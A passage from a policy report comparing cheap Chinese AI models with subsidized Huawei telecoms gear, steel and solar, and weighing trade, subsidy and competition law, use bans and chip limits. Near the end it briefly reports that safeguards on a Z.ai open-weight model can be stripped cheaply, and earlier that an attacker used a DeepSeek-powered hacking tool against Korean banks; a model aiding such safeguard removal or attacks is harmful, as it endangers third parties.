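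Unlike steel, a model costs almost nothing to copy. When a steel mill closes, rivals no longer have to compete with its output. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, anyone could still run the models it has released, so rivals would get little relief beyond not having to compete with its future models.

Customs officers can stop a shipment of steel or solar panels at a port, but a downloaded model does not pass through a port. Trade law may still apply to paid access to models, but restrictions would be even easier to get around than they are for steel. A company that could not buy from a Chinese developer could use the same model through a host in another country or run it on its own machines.

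The most important difference between AI and these products is how they affect people who don't buy them. A subsidized solar panel is as safe as any other and usually replaces dirtier power, so other people benefit when more panels are installed. Most of the harm from steel occurs at the mill, where a government can regulate it. An AI model can harm other people wherever someone uses it. Cheaper models will lead to more useful work and also more fraud and hacking, and how much more depends on the safeguards. The success of cheap solar power therefore doesn't mean that cheap AI will turn out as well. Telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE is a closer comparison, because a flaw in a cheap network can harm people who had no say in buying it.

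## Telecoms equipment: what cheap networks did to rivals and to security

Huawei grew from a little-known maker of phone switches into the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, estimated that the company had access to as much as $75 billion in Chinese state support as it grew. Analysts and customers said this support helped Huawei undercut its rivals' prices by some 30%.

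| Kind of support | Estimate | Part that would count as a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and credit lines from state banks | $46 billion | The interest saved, plus the value of loans that no private bank would have made |
| Tax relief, 2008–2018 | Up to $25 billion | All of it, if the relief was limited to certain industries |
| Discounts on land | $2 billion | All of it, if the estimate of the market price is right |
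| Grants since 2008 | $1.6 billion | All of it |

The $46 billion includes more than $30 billion in credit lines that two state banks offered to Huawei's customers. Huawei said that customers had seldom used more than 10% of the largest line. In 2011, however, one of its executives said the bank offering that line had lent customers $10 billion since 2004. Both statements could be true if some customers repaid their loans before others borrowed.

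The banks lent to customers in developing countries at about 3%, roughly half the Chinese benchmark rate. Even if borrowers had taken the whole $46 billion at a discount of three percentage points, they would have saved about $1.4 billion a year. So the true subsidy was probably well below $75 billion.

A cheap loan can be worth more to the seller than the interest it saves the buyer, because its terms can shut out rivals. In 2009 Huawei offered Pakistan a surveillance system for Islamabad that the government could not afford. A Chinese state bank agreed to lend $124.7 million over 20 years and waive most of the interest, on condition that Pakistan buy from Huawei. Pakistan then skipped competitive bidding, so no rival could win the contract by offering a better product.

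Huawei replied that it had never received "any additional or special treatment", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*. The company said state research grants amounted to less than 0.3% of its revenue, as Converge Digest reported, and noted that other technology companies could claim the same tax breaks. That is a fair answer to a charge of favoritism, but tax relief for a whole industry can still be a subsidy.

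Western suppliers had state help too. By 2018, Swedish export authorities had provided about $10 billion in credit assistance for the country's technology and telecoms sector. But in the five years to 2018, Huawei received 17 times as much in direct grants as Nokia, and Ericsson reported none.

Yap gave no total for ZTE, the other large Chinese supplier, which is state-owned. Both companies also benefited from a protected home market, which the $75 billion does not include. ITIF's *How China’s Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020) quotes Huawei's founder as saying in 2002 that without this protection "Huawei would no longer exist". ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants allied countries to stop buying from both companies.

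### Why Europe imposed no duties

In 2010 the European Commission found that Chinese modem makers, including Huawei, had benefited from subsidies, according to a confidential report that Yap saw. The Commission ended its investigation early after the company that had complained reached a "cooperation agreement" with Huawei.

The Commission tried again in May 2013, this time with mobile network equipment. The EU imported just over €1 billion of it a year from China. The Commission decided in principle to investigate dumping and subsidies, but held off while it negotiated with Beijing. No manufacturer had asked for the case. According to the European Commission's *Statement by EU Trade Commissioner Karel De Gucht on mobile telecommunications networks* (2013), opening a case on the Commission's own initiative offers a "shield" to companies that might face retaliation for complaining.

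Even so, Europe's manufacturers clearly opposed an investigation, according to Fierce Network's *EU says it's ready to launch trade probe into Chinese vendors*. Most member states opposed it too, according to insiders quoted in *EU to probe into Chinese mobile telecom firms* (2013), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

In March 2014 the Commission dropped the dumping case, on the grounds that subsidies were the real problem. The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, called a bank credit line of tens of billions a "huge subsidy", according to the legal news service Out-Law. The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. Agence Europe's *Telecoms equipment* (2014) noted that President Xi Jinping was about to visit Brussels and that China had just settled two dumping cases of its own, one against German polysilicon.

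The Commission gave up the subsidy case that October. EU Reporter's *EU and China settle telecoms case at Joint Committee* (2014) lists what Europe got in return: an independent body to monitor both markets, access for European companies to China's standards body, equal treatment in bids for public research money, and further talks on export credits. The Commission never ruled on whether Chinese subsidies had injured European producers, so the lack of duties does not show that the subsidies caused no injury.

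### What happened to Nortel, Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia

In the late 1990s the two largest equipment makers were Lucent, an American company, and Nortel, a Canadian one. Nortel made up more than a third of the value of the Toronto stock exchange. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Lucent merged with Alcatel of France, and Nokia later bought the combined company.

ITIF's claim that Nortel would certainly have survived if Huawei had not existed is too strong. The University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014), which drew on interviews with Nortel's executives and most of its major customers, attributes the collapse to a combination of outside shocks and managers' decisions. Those decisions included a buying spree that distracted the company and a return to research on new technology that came too late, according to Research Money's *Nortel doomed by tech blind spots,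 buying binge and failure to listen*. The lead researcher, Jonathan Calof, called Nortel "a failure 20 years in the making", which would put the start of its decline at a time when Huawei was a two-year-old start-up.

ITIF also makes a weaker but much more plausible claim, that Chinese competition made it harder for Nortel and Lucent to recover from their own mistakes and the market crash of the early 2000s. One of those mistakes was financing new phone companies that could not survive. Western suppliers had therefore also used credit to win customers, though with private money.

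Ericsson came under pressure later. Its revenue fell by 10% in 2016, and it cut its dividend by almost three-quarters. Fortune's *New Ericsson CEO Says Tough Decisions Lie Ahead* (2017) mentions competition from Nokia and Huawei and a weakening market. Ericsson's workforce shrank from 111,464 in 2016 to 95,359 in 2018, according to Industrivärden, an investment company that owns Ericsson shares.

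Yet Ericsson reported that it raised research and development spending by over 6 billion kronor in 2017 and hired 2,000 engineers for it, while saving 6 billion kronor elsewhere. BloombergQuint's *Ericsson Cost-Cutting Plan Ends at R&D Department's Doorstep* (2017) describes an investor's demands for faster and deeper cuts, which Ericsson resisted. A company that loses sales to a cheap rival can therefore choose to protect the work that makes its product better.

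Research took a larger share of sales at both Ericsson and Nokia in 2018 than in 2008, according to ITIF, but the amount they spent on it could still have fallen. For example, if a company's sales fall from $40 billion to $30 billion while the share it spends on research rises from 15% to 18%, its research spending falls from $6 billion to $5.4 billion. Nokia's figures for the two years are also hard to compare because it sold its phone business and bought Alcatel-Lucent in between.

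ITIF estimated what would have happened without Huawei and ZTE by assigning their sales from 2015 to 2018 to Ericsson and Nokia. Because the European companies spent a larger share of sales on research, the industry's total research spending would have been 20%, or $6.4 billion, higher. The estimate assumes the European companies would have kept spending the same share with two fewer rivals. If they had cut it by a sixth, for example from 18% of sales to 15%, the whole gain would have disappeared. ITIF itself thinks competition from Huawei and ZTE probably pushed Ericsson and Nokia to focus more on innovation.

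None of these figures separates security work from other research. Ericsson's extra engineers may have made its equipment more secure, or they may have rushed out new features for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. No published study appears to have measured whether Ericsson, Nokia or Nortel cut security work because of Chinese competition. Telecoms therefore offers little direct evidence on whether a cheap rival makes other companies less careful, but much better evidence on the security of the cheap product itself.

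### What British inspectors found

Britain let Huawei supply its phone networks on condition that experts could examine the equipment. Since 2010 they have worked at a centre that Huawei owns. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, oversees the centre. According to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security.

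Some of the defects were basic. Software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security component, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find and repair every affected copy. A later version of the software had only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

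The inspectors also looked at how the base station handled data from outside the network. A safe function for copying data in memory first checks that the data will fit. Without that check, an attacker may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. Huawei's own rules banned the unsafe functions, but these functions still made up between 9% and 22% of the calls, depending on the type of function. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

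The centre also could not confirm that the Huawei source code it read had produced the software running in British networks, which limited what any inspection could prove.

The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) responded that the findings confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The findings did not confirm this, because inspectors who cannot match the code to the running software cannot rule out a backdoor. Even without a backdoor, careless engineering is dangerous, since criminals and any hostile government can exploit the flaws.

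Huawei was slow to fix the problems that inspectors found. In 2010 British officials first told it to keep proper track of its software versions, and in 2016 it rejected a report on many of the same problems. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no credible plan. A year later the board still lacked confidence in the program, according to Commsrisk, and the centre had found a vulnerability of "national significance".

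Huawei's low prices may not have caused its poor security. The company spent about 14% of its sales on research between 2017 and 2019, so it could have afforded better engineering. The board also did not examine Ericsson's or Nokia's software, which might have had serious flaws too.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019) put much of the blame for weak security on incentives. Phone companies had too little reason to manage security risks, and suppliers' business models did not always give security enough priority. The department called Huawei an extreme example, whose practices may have been good for business but bad for security.

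### How long it took to act

In 2012, well before the British findings, the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked.

In 2020, Congress created a program to pay for removing the equipment and gave it $1.9 billion. Phone companies initially asked for about $5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, approved costs of $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than the program had. The FCC could at first offer companies only about 39.5% of their approved costs, which left a company with $10 million in approved costs about $6 million short (FCC, 2026).

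Congress covered the $3.08 billion shortfall in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the money. The main deadline for finishing the work was May 8, 2026. Five weeks later, companies had certified removal in only 53 of 126 projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the other projects had extensions. The companies blamed the early lack of money, supply delays, labor shortages and bad weather.

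The program also let phone companies keep what they had saved on cheap equipment while the public paid to replace it. This may have been the only way to get small companies to act, but a buyer that expects the government to pay for removal has less reason to avoid a risky supplier.

Britain changed the buyers' incentives instead. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires phone companies to identify and reduce security risks, including those from suppliers, and lets the regulator fine them up to 10% of turnover. A later advisory report published by the UK government said the law placed a high burden on phone companies but was important for security. The EU adopted a similar duty for phone companies in 2009, and that duty has been part of a broader cybersecurity law since October 2024. These duties apply regardless of who made the equipment or whether a government subsidized it.

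Britain also ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia had dominated the supply of equipment that connects customers to the network, so the order leaves Britain dependent mainly on the other two. If either company goes out of business or its equipment has a serious flaw, phone companies will have few alternatives.

### Are Chinese AI models the next Huawei?

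The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE equipment in its joint report of November 2026. The chairmen described a cheap foreign product that works well enough, spreads widely, and later costs taxpayers billions to remove.

Cheap AI models can create hidden dependence, as cheap telecoms equipment did. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from. Phone companies at least knew which equipment they had installed, so the FCC could draw up a list of projects. No government has a comparable list for AI models.

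It also holds for buyers' incentives. The British review supports the view that buyers give too little weight to risks that fall partly on others. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further, telling Smalley that companies will "as always" ignore security and safety for a lower upfront cost. "Always" is an exaggeration, since many phone companies paid more for Ericsson or Nokia.

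The comparison is weaker on the supplier's control over its customers. A phone company relies on its supplier for repairs and software updates, while a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines needs nothing more from the developer. The company can also disconnect the model from the internet, so no data can reach China. The chairmen noted that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, but a developer cannot take back a model it has released under a permissive licence.

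Open-weight models are easier to inspect than Huawei's equipment in one way, because anyone can confirm that two copies of a model are identical. A flaw found in the published version will therefore be in every unmodified copy. British inspectors had no such assurance about Huawei's software, but they could read its source code and spot an unsafe function. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so testers may miss harmful behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances.

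Replacing AI models would probably also cost far less per user than replacing network equipment, though finding the models could take a long time. The chairmen estimated that replacing a model can take months of work, mostly for companies that have built it deeply into their products. Replacing network equipment requires new hardware and crews to install it, and many American phone companies had not finished six years after Congress created the program. Companies also change models often as better ones appear.

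The biggest difference is that an open-weight model can harm people who neither use it nor depend on anyone who does. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cited public reports that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could still have used that tool if the banks had removed every Chinese model from their own systems.

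## Using trade, subsidy and competition law

Governments already have laws against subsidized imports, dumping and predatory pricing, so an official who wants to act against cheap Chinese AI models would probably start there. Legislators wrote most of the trade laws for physical goods. Even if a law makes a Chinese model more expensive, it does not control how competing developers spend any extra revenue.

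### Is a model a good?

American anti-dumping law covers only "foreign merchandise". Under the U.S. Code's *Antidumping duties imposed*, the Commerce Department must find that the merchandise sells in the United States for less than its fair value. The International Trade Commission (ITC) must find that the imports injure an American industry, threaten to injure one, or hold back the creation of one. The duty is the normal value, usually the home-market price, minus the export price. The Code's *Countervailing duties imposed* also covers only merchandise.

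The line between goods and services is not always clear. *United States v. Eurodif S. A.* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a French company that enriched uranium for American power companies. Some customers supplied raw uranium and paid for the enrichment, so the company said it was selling them a service. The Commerce Department treated the deals as sales of goods, and the court upheld its decision because officials may look at economic reality instead of the wording of a contract. The court said that someone who takes dirty shirts to a laundry is clearly buying a cleaning service, while someone who gives a chipmaker cash and sand is clearly buying chips.

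An official could argue that an API customer is like the person with the sand, because a short prompt contributes little to the finished text. But the power companies received a physical product, whatever their contracts called it, and an API customer does not. The court also relied on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the Commerce Department would now find its case harder to make.

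A 2015 appeals court decision makes an anti-dumping case against downloaded files look weak, even though a download seems more like a product. The case concerned digital models for straightening teeth, which a company sent electronically from Pakistan to the United States. Managing IP's *US ITC* reports that the court read "articles" in a law against unfair imports to mean only "material things". The US International Trade Commission therefore could not block the files. According to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses ITC*, the judges split 2–1. Their decision does not settle what "merchandise" means in anti-dumping law. The American tariff schedule also excludes telecommunications transmissions from the goods it covers.

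Legal scholars also question treating AI models as goods under WTO rules. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls a general classification of generative AI as goods "legally and strategically untenable" and starts from the rules on services. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that AI blurs the boundary between goods and services and that neither set of rules handles it well.

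If AI models count as services, WTO law offers almost no remedy against subsidies. The WTO's 1995 services agreement required members to negotiate subsidy rules, but they have never agreed on any. A country that believes another's subsidy is hurting its service companies can ask for talks, and the other country must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

### The lapsed ban on digital duties

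From 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software. The promise expired on March 30, 2026. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. The General Council made no decision on the lapsed promise in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

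Some members have kept the ban on these duties among themselves through a separate agreement on electronic commerce, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. The agreement had 67 participants by October, when the United States objected to the WTO's director-general acting as its official depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

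A country outside that agreement can now tax downloads without breaking the old promise. But the lapse does not make downloads merchandise under American law, and if the United States taxed them, it would be taxing something it had just asked other countries to keep duty-free.

### Price and injury when the weights are free

Even if courts accepted that models are goods, officials would struggle to calculate a duty. For Chinese products, the Commerce Department usually ignores prices and costs in China and values the inputs at prices from a comparable market economy. The main input for a hosted model is computing power. Suppose a developer needs one hour of chip time to generate text that it sells for $3. If a chip rents for $2 an hour in one reference country and $4 in another, officials would find dumping only if they used the $4 price.

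A free open-weight model costs nothing at home or abroad, so comparing the two prices shows no dumping. The department could instead compare the export price with the model's full cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train and was downloaded a million times, that would be $200 per download before any profit. But duties are normally a percentage of an import's value, so the duty on a free model would still be zero.

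It is also unclear who would pay an import duty. A developer can upload its weights once to Hugging Face, and Americans may then download them from a server in the United States. If an American host runs the model for an American customer, that sale involves no import.

The evidence of injury is mixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money, which means other developers have lost sales. The ITC also considers whether imports have stopped American producers from raising prices, and Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise fits that description. But Anthropic and OpenAI have grown quickly, and they compete with each other as well as with Chinese developers.

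The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, which might support another argument, that imports have held back a domestic industry. However, Nvidia and OpenAI already publish open-weight models, so the ITC might decide that the industry exists and require proof of ordinary injury.

A countervailing duty would probably be too small to change much, because it can only offset the subsidy. Z.ai's other income in the first half of 2026 equaled 4.3% of its revenue. If all that income had been government grants, a matching duty would have raised the price of GLM-5.2 from $4.40 to $4.59 per million output tokens. Hidden support, such as cheap computing power, could justify a higher duty. The Commerce Department can also impose much higher rates when a company or government refuses to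 answer its questions, but those rates would be a poor measure of the actual subsidy.

Trade remedies fit AI better when it is built into a machine, because customs officers can inspect and tax the machine. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes a recommendation to investigate dumping of Chinese robots.

### Section 301

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives American officials more discretion. The U.S. Code (2024) lets the US trade representative (USTR) act against a foreign country's practice that is unreasonable or discriminatory and that burdens or restricts American commerce. It allows action on "any goods or services" and does not require USTR to calculate a subsidy or a dumping margin. Such action could include fees or restrictions on Chinese AI services.

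Section 301 covers only a foreign government's own practices. China's computing vouchers might qualify, but a private company's price cut would not by itself. USTR has investigated online services before. Its case against Brazil covered digital trade and electronic payments, according to International Trade Insights' *Section 301 tariffs*.

The current overcapacity cases do not cover AI models. On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies' excess manufacturing capacity was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. C.H. Robinson's *U.S. Announces New Section 301 Investigations* (2026) reproduces USTR's list of example sectors, which includes semiconductors, robotics, steel and solar modules but not AI models. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), most Chinese goods would face a tariff of up to 20%, minus an existing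 duty over forced labor; nothing is in effect yet, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

USTR would therefore need a new investigation and a carefully chosen remedy. A tariff on Chinese furniture would not raise the price of DeepSeek's API and could only pressure Beijing to change its support for AI. A fee on API access would raise the price directly, but customers could avoid it by switching to an American host.

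Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global overcapacity. One reason to share that worry is that the list of 14 includes the European Union, Japan and South Korea, whose cooperation would help in any dispute with China over subsidies.

### The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, avoids the question of whether a model is a good. It covers companies that receive subsidies from any non-EU government and do business in the EU, including those that sell services. A case can start in three ways:

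- **Mergers.** Companies must notify a deal if the target, or one of the merging companies, has EU revenue of at least €500 million and the companies involved received more than €50 million from non-EU governments over the previous three years.
- **Public contracts.** Bidders must notify if a contract is worth at least €250 million and they received at least €4 million from one non-EU country over three years.
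- **The European Commission's own initiative.** The Commission can investigate any other situation, whatever its size.

Independent Chinese developers are far below the merger threshold. Z.ai's worldwide revenue was only $142 million in the first half of 2026. Few AI contracts reach the €250 million threshold either. The Commission would therefore have to open a case itself and show that a subsidy distorted competition in the EU. The regulation treats subsidies of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to distort competition. Even if the Commission found a distortion, it could weigh the harm against benefits such as cheaper tools for European companies.

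Private accounts would be less of an obstacle than in some trade cases. In April 2024 the Commission raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and EU courts refused to suspend the Commission's demands for data held in China. The Commission cannot raid a developer that has no European office, but it can decide a case on the evidence it has if a company will not cooperate.

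The Commission can order a company to repay a subsidy, reduce its presence in the market, license its technology on fair terms or publish research results. Requiring licensing or publication would do little to restrain a developer that already gives its models away, and published research could help other developers catch up.

The best-known cases so far involve a telecoms operator, a chemicals company and makers of trains, solar panels, wind turbines and scanners, but no AI developer or cloud company. The regulation applies equally to American companies, so if a Gulf state fund overpaid for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the excess could be a foreign subsidy.

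### Predatory pricing in the United States

American competition law sets a two-part test for predatory pricing, which the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1993 case about cigarettes. The plaintiff must prove that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its cost and was likely to recoup its losses later by charging more than a competitive price. Courts often use average variable cost, which is the cost per unit of inputs that change with output. For a hosted model, that is close to the cost of serving it.

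Most of the leading Chinese API prices would be lawful under the first part of the predatory pricing test, since they probably cover the serving cost. The second part, which requires showing that the developer could recover its losses, is even harder for a plaintiff to prove. If a developer lost $1 billion a year for three years to drive out its rivals, it would need an extra $1 billion a year for more than four years to recover its losses, assuming a 10% discount rate. Few AI models stay competitive for that long, and high prices would attract new sellers.

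The Supreme Court was skeptical of a similar claim in 1986, when American television makers accused Japanese companies of conspiring to sell at a loss for about two decades. The court doubted that anyone would accept losses for that long to gain a monopoly. The Japanese companies had still not gained one, and two American companies remained the largest sellers.

That reasoning assumes that the seller wants to make money. A government might fund losses indefinitely to gain influence, and the American test would not cover that. The House Homeland Security Committee cites Chinese state researchers who wrote of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The wording suggests a plan to make foreigners dependent, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot expects to recover its losses by raising prices.

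Free open-weight models are even harder to challenge under American competition law. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that IBM and other companies had broken that law by giving away the Linux operating system. The companies could not later charge a monopoly price because the licence kept the software free. DeepSeek's MIT licence has a similar effect for the models it covers.

### Predatory pricing in Europe

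EU law does not require proof of recoupment, but the seller must already be dominant, which large market shares usually help to prove. Courts presume a dominant company's price is abusive if it is below average variable cost. If the price is above that but below average total cost, it is abusive only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

No Chinese developer seems to be dominant in Europe. Even on OpenRouter, where Chinese models lead in token share, several competing companies split that share. Regulators may have a more realistic case against a popular American service. OpenAI sells well below full cost, so if regulators found it dominant in some market, the outcome could depend on its internal plans for competitors.

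In 2012 a Paris court ruled against Google for giving businesses free access to its maps, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2015. A developer of free AI models would have a good defense if each extra download cost it almost nothing, so a plaintiff would have to persuade the court to count the cost of training.

### China's own pricing law

Since 1998, China's Pricing Law has banned below-cost sales meant to drive out competitors. It covers intangible assets and paid services, so it suits AI models better than American anti-dumping law does. However, it applies only to pricing within China.

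In July 2025, as part of the campaign against ruinous competition, Chinese officials published draft amendments to clarify when below-cost pricing is illegal. Wang reports that many observers doubt the government will enforce the campaign strictly, because low prices spread new technology through the economy. Wang also reports that the country's price war cut API prices by more than 90%. Use on public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024.

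The campaign has extended to AI infrastructure. Wang found that officials had tightened approvals for new data centers and told local governments to avoid duplicate investment. The campaign has had no obvious effect on model prices. Xiaomi, Tencent and Alibaba all announced deep price cuts in 2026, well after the draft appeared.

Stricter enforcement could give Chinese developers more money for safety work, but it could also increase the price pressure on their foreign rivals. If Chinese developers had to raise prices at home, they might shift their discounts abroad, which would be dumping.

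### What enforcement would cost

A government would have to raise the cost per task of Kimi K3.1 Pro by about 183%, from $2.11 to $5.98, to remove its price advantage over Claude Opus 5.5. A company that ran a million tasks a month would pay $3.87 million more each month. Some customers would stop using AI for less valuable work, and others would run an open-weight model themselves to avoid the charge.

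China might retaliate too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. China may not always follow through. *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that Beijing held off on retaliation in July. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so retaliation would probably fall on other American exporters, as it did on polysilicon makers in the solar dispute.

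Other governments could apply the same tests to American developers. Dividing full cost by revenue roughly indicates the duty needed to bring each company's average price up to full cost: 186% for OpenAI, 223% for Z.ai, 285% for MiniMax and nothing for Anthropic. A real investigation would probably give lower figures, because officials can spread research costs over several years and make allowances for new products. But it would be hard to design a full-cost test that Z.ai would fail and OpenAI would pass.

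The effect on safety is uncertain even if a remedy works, because higher margins give a developer more reason to protect its reputation but also increase the reward for winning the race. A remedy that kept a subsidized developer out of the frontier race could reduce the pressure on the others. None of these laws is well suited to that, because they regulate sales, while a developer's place in the race depends on its research.

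A minimum price would be an especially poor choice because Chinese developers would keep the extra money, as solar manufacturers did, and could spend it on training their next models.

| Instrument | Does it apply to AI models? | What officials or plaintiffs must prove | Likely effect on safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duty | Probably not to API access or downloads | A price below normal value, and injury to domestic producers | Little; rivals might earn more from hosted models, but free weights would remain |
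| Countervailing duty | Probably not to API access or downloads | A specific subsidy, and injury to domestic producers | Very little, since the known subsidies would justify only small duties |
| Section 301 | Yes, but USTR would need a new investigation | An unreasonable or discriminatory government practice that burdens American commerce | None from tariffs on unrelated goods, unless China changes its policy; uncertain from fees on AI services |
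| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Yes, if the developer does business in the EU | A foreign subsidy that distorts competition in the EU | Uncertain; repayment could weaken a subsidized developer and cut its own safety budget |
| American predatory pricing law | Yes, but most claims would probably fail | A price below cost, and likely recoupment | Little, because a successful case is unlikely |
| EU predatory pricing law | Only to dominant sellers | A price below average variable cost, or below average total cost with a plan to eliminate a competitor | Uncertain; it could restrain an American developer sooner than a Chinese one |
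| China's Pricing Law | Yes, for paid sales within China | A price below cost, and intent to drive out competitors or monopolize the market | Could leave Chinese developers more money for safety, but might move their discounts abroad |

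## Restricting Chinese models and the inputs they depend on

A duty would still let customers buy Chinese models at a higher price. A government can also forbid some customers to use them, or cut Chinese developers off from the chips and American model outputs that help them build new ones. Limits on use mainly affect the revenue of competing developers, while limits on inputs mainly affect their lead over Chinese developers.

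### Limits on use

The most detailed American proposals come from the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted frontier AI developers, which compete with the Chinese models and would gain from limits on them.

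Smalley lists several of the committee report's 12 recommendations, which are not legally binding. The table compares them with measures that are further along, including a bill described by The Star.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep DeepSeek's AI off Defense Department systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Ban DeepSeek on state government devices | In force in Texas and some other states |
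| Publicize the risks of Chinese open models | Proposed in a bill before Congress |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work | Urged by the House report |
| Bar them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Urged by the House report |
| Create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product | Urged by the House report |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | Urged by the House report, though the Commerce Department already tests some |

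None of these measures would stop an ordinary company from using a Chinese model for its own business. In its press release, the Homeland Security Committee urges removing Chinese models only from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work could still lead companies to stop using them for other customers. Suppose a software company saves $5 million a year by using a Chinese model for all its customers, and maintaining a second version for federal customers would cost $2 million a year. The company would keep both versions. If the Chinese model saved it only $1 million a year, it would drop the model everywhere.

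A company that drops a Chinese model may not turn to OpenAI or Anthropic. At the per-task costs that Artificial Analysis measured, work that costs $1 million on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $2.83 million on Claude Opus 5.5. If the company moved 30% of that work to Opus, Anthropic would gain about $850,000 in sales. The company might move the rest to a cheap American open-weight model or stop doing it. Limits on use would therefore restore some of the leading developers' revenue but would not help those developers stay ahead.

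Federal contract bans would also leave the free models available to criminals. The committees reported that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. A ban would therefore not increase the amount of harm that American developers' safeguards against misuse prevent.

The better argument for limits in sensitive settings is that they protect people directly. If a model with hidden flaws helps run a power grid, it endangers everyone connected to the grid. A ban in such settings could be worthwhile even if it had no effect on OpenAI's safety budget.

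### Knowing which models a product contains

An AI bill of materials would work somewhat like a food ingredient list. A hospital that bought scheduling software could check which model the software used, then look up how that model performed in safety tests.

Disclosure could improve incentives in a way that a ban does not. The developer in the earlier example on reputation needed a margin of $4 million a year because customers had only a one-in-four chance of noticing that it had skimped. If disclosure helped customers trace faults to the model and raised that chance to one in two, $2 million would be enough. A label that gives only the country of origin would not have this effect, because it doesn't tell customers how safe the model is.

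The list could also be wrong, because a supplier may not know the origin of a model that another company has renamed. Inspectors can easily match an exact copy to the original, but a retrained copy takes more work to identify. If the supplier offers only an API, outsiders cannot examine the weights at all.

### What limits on use would cost

The three companies in the House investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. The committees concluded that companies choose these models for similar reasons.

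Airbnb and DoorDash could afford to switch. A start-up with $10 million in sales that spent $1 million on K3.1 Pro would have more trouble, since moving all that work to Opus would cost another $1.83 million, or 18% of its sales. American open-weight models are cheaper than Opus, but the committees found none that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, says the committees examined whether American policy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

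### Limits on chips

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules at different times. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 officials stopped refusing by default exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case under strict conditions. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

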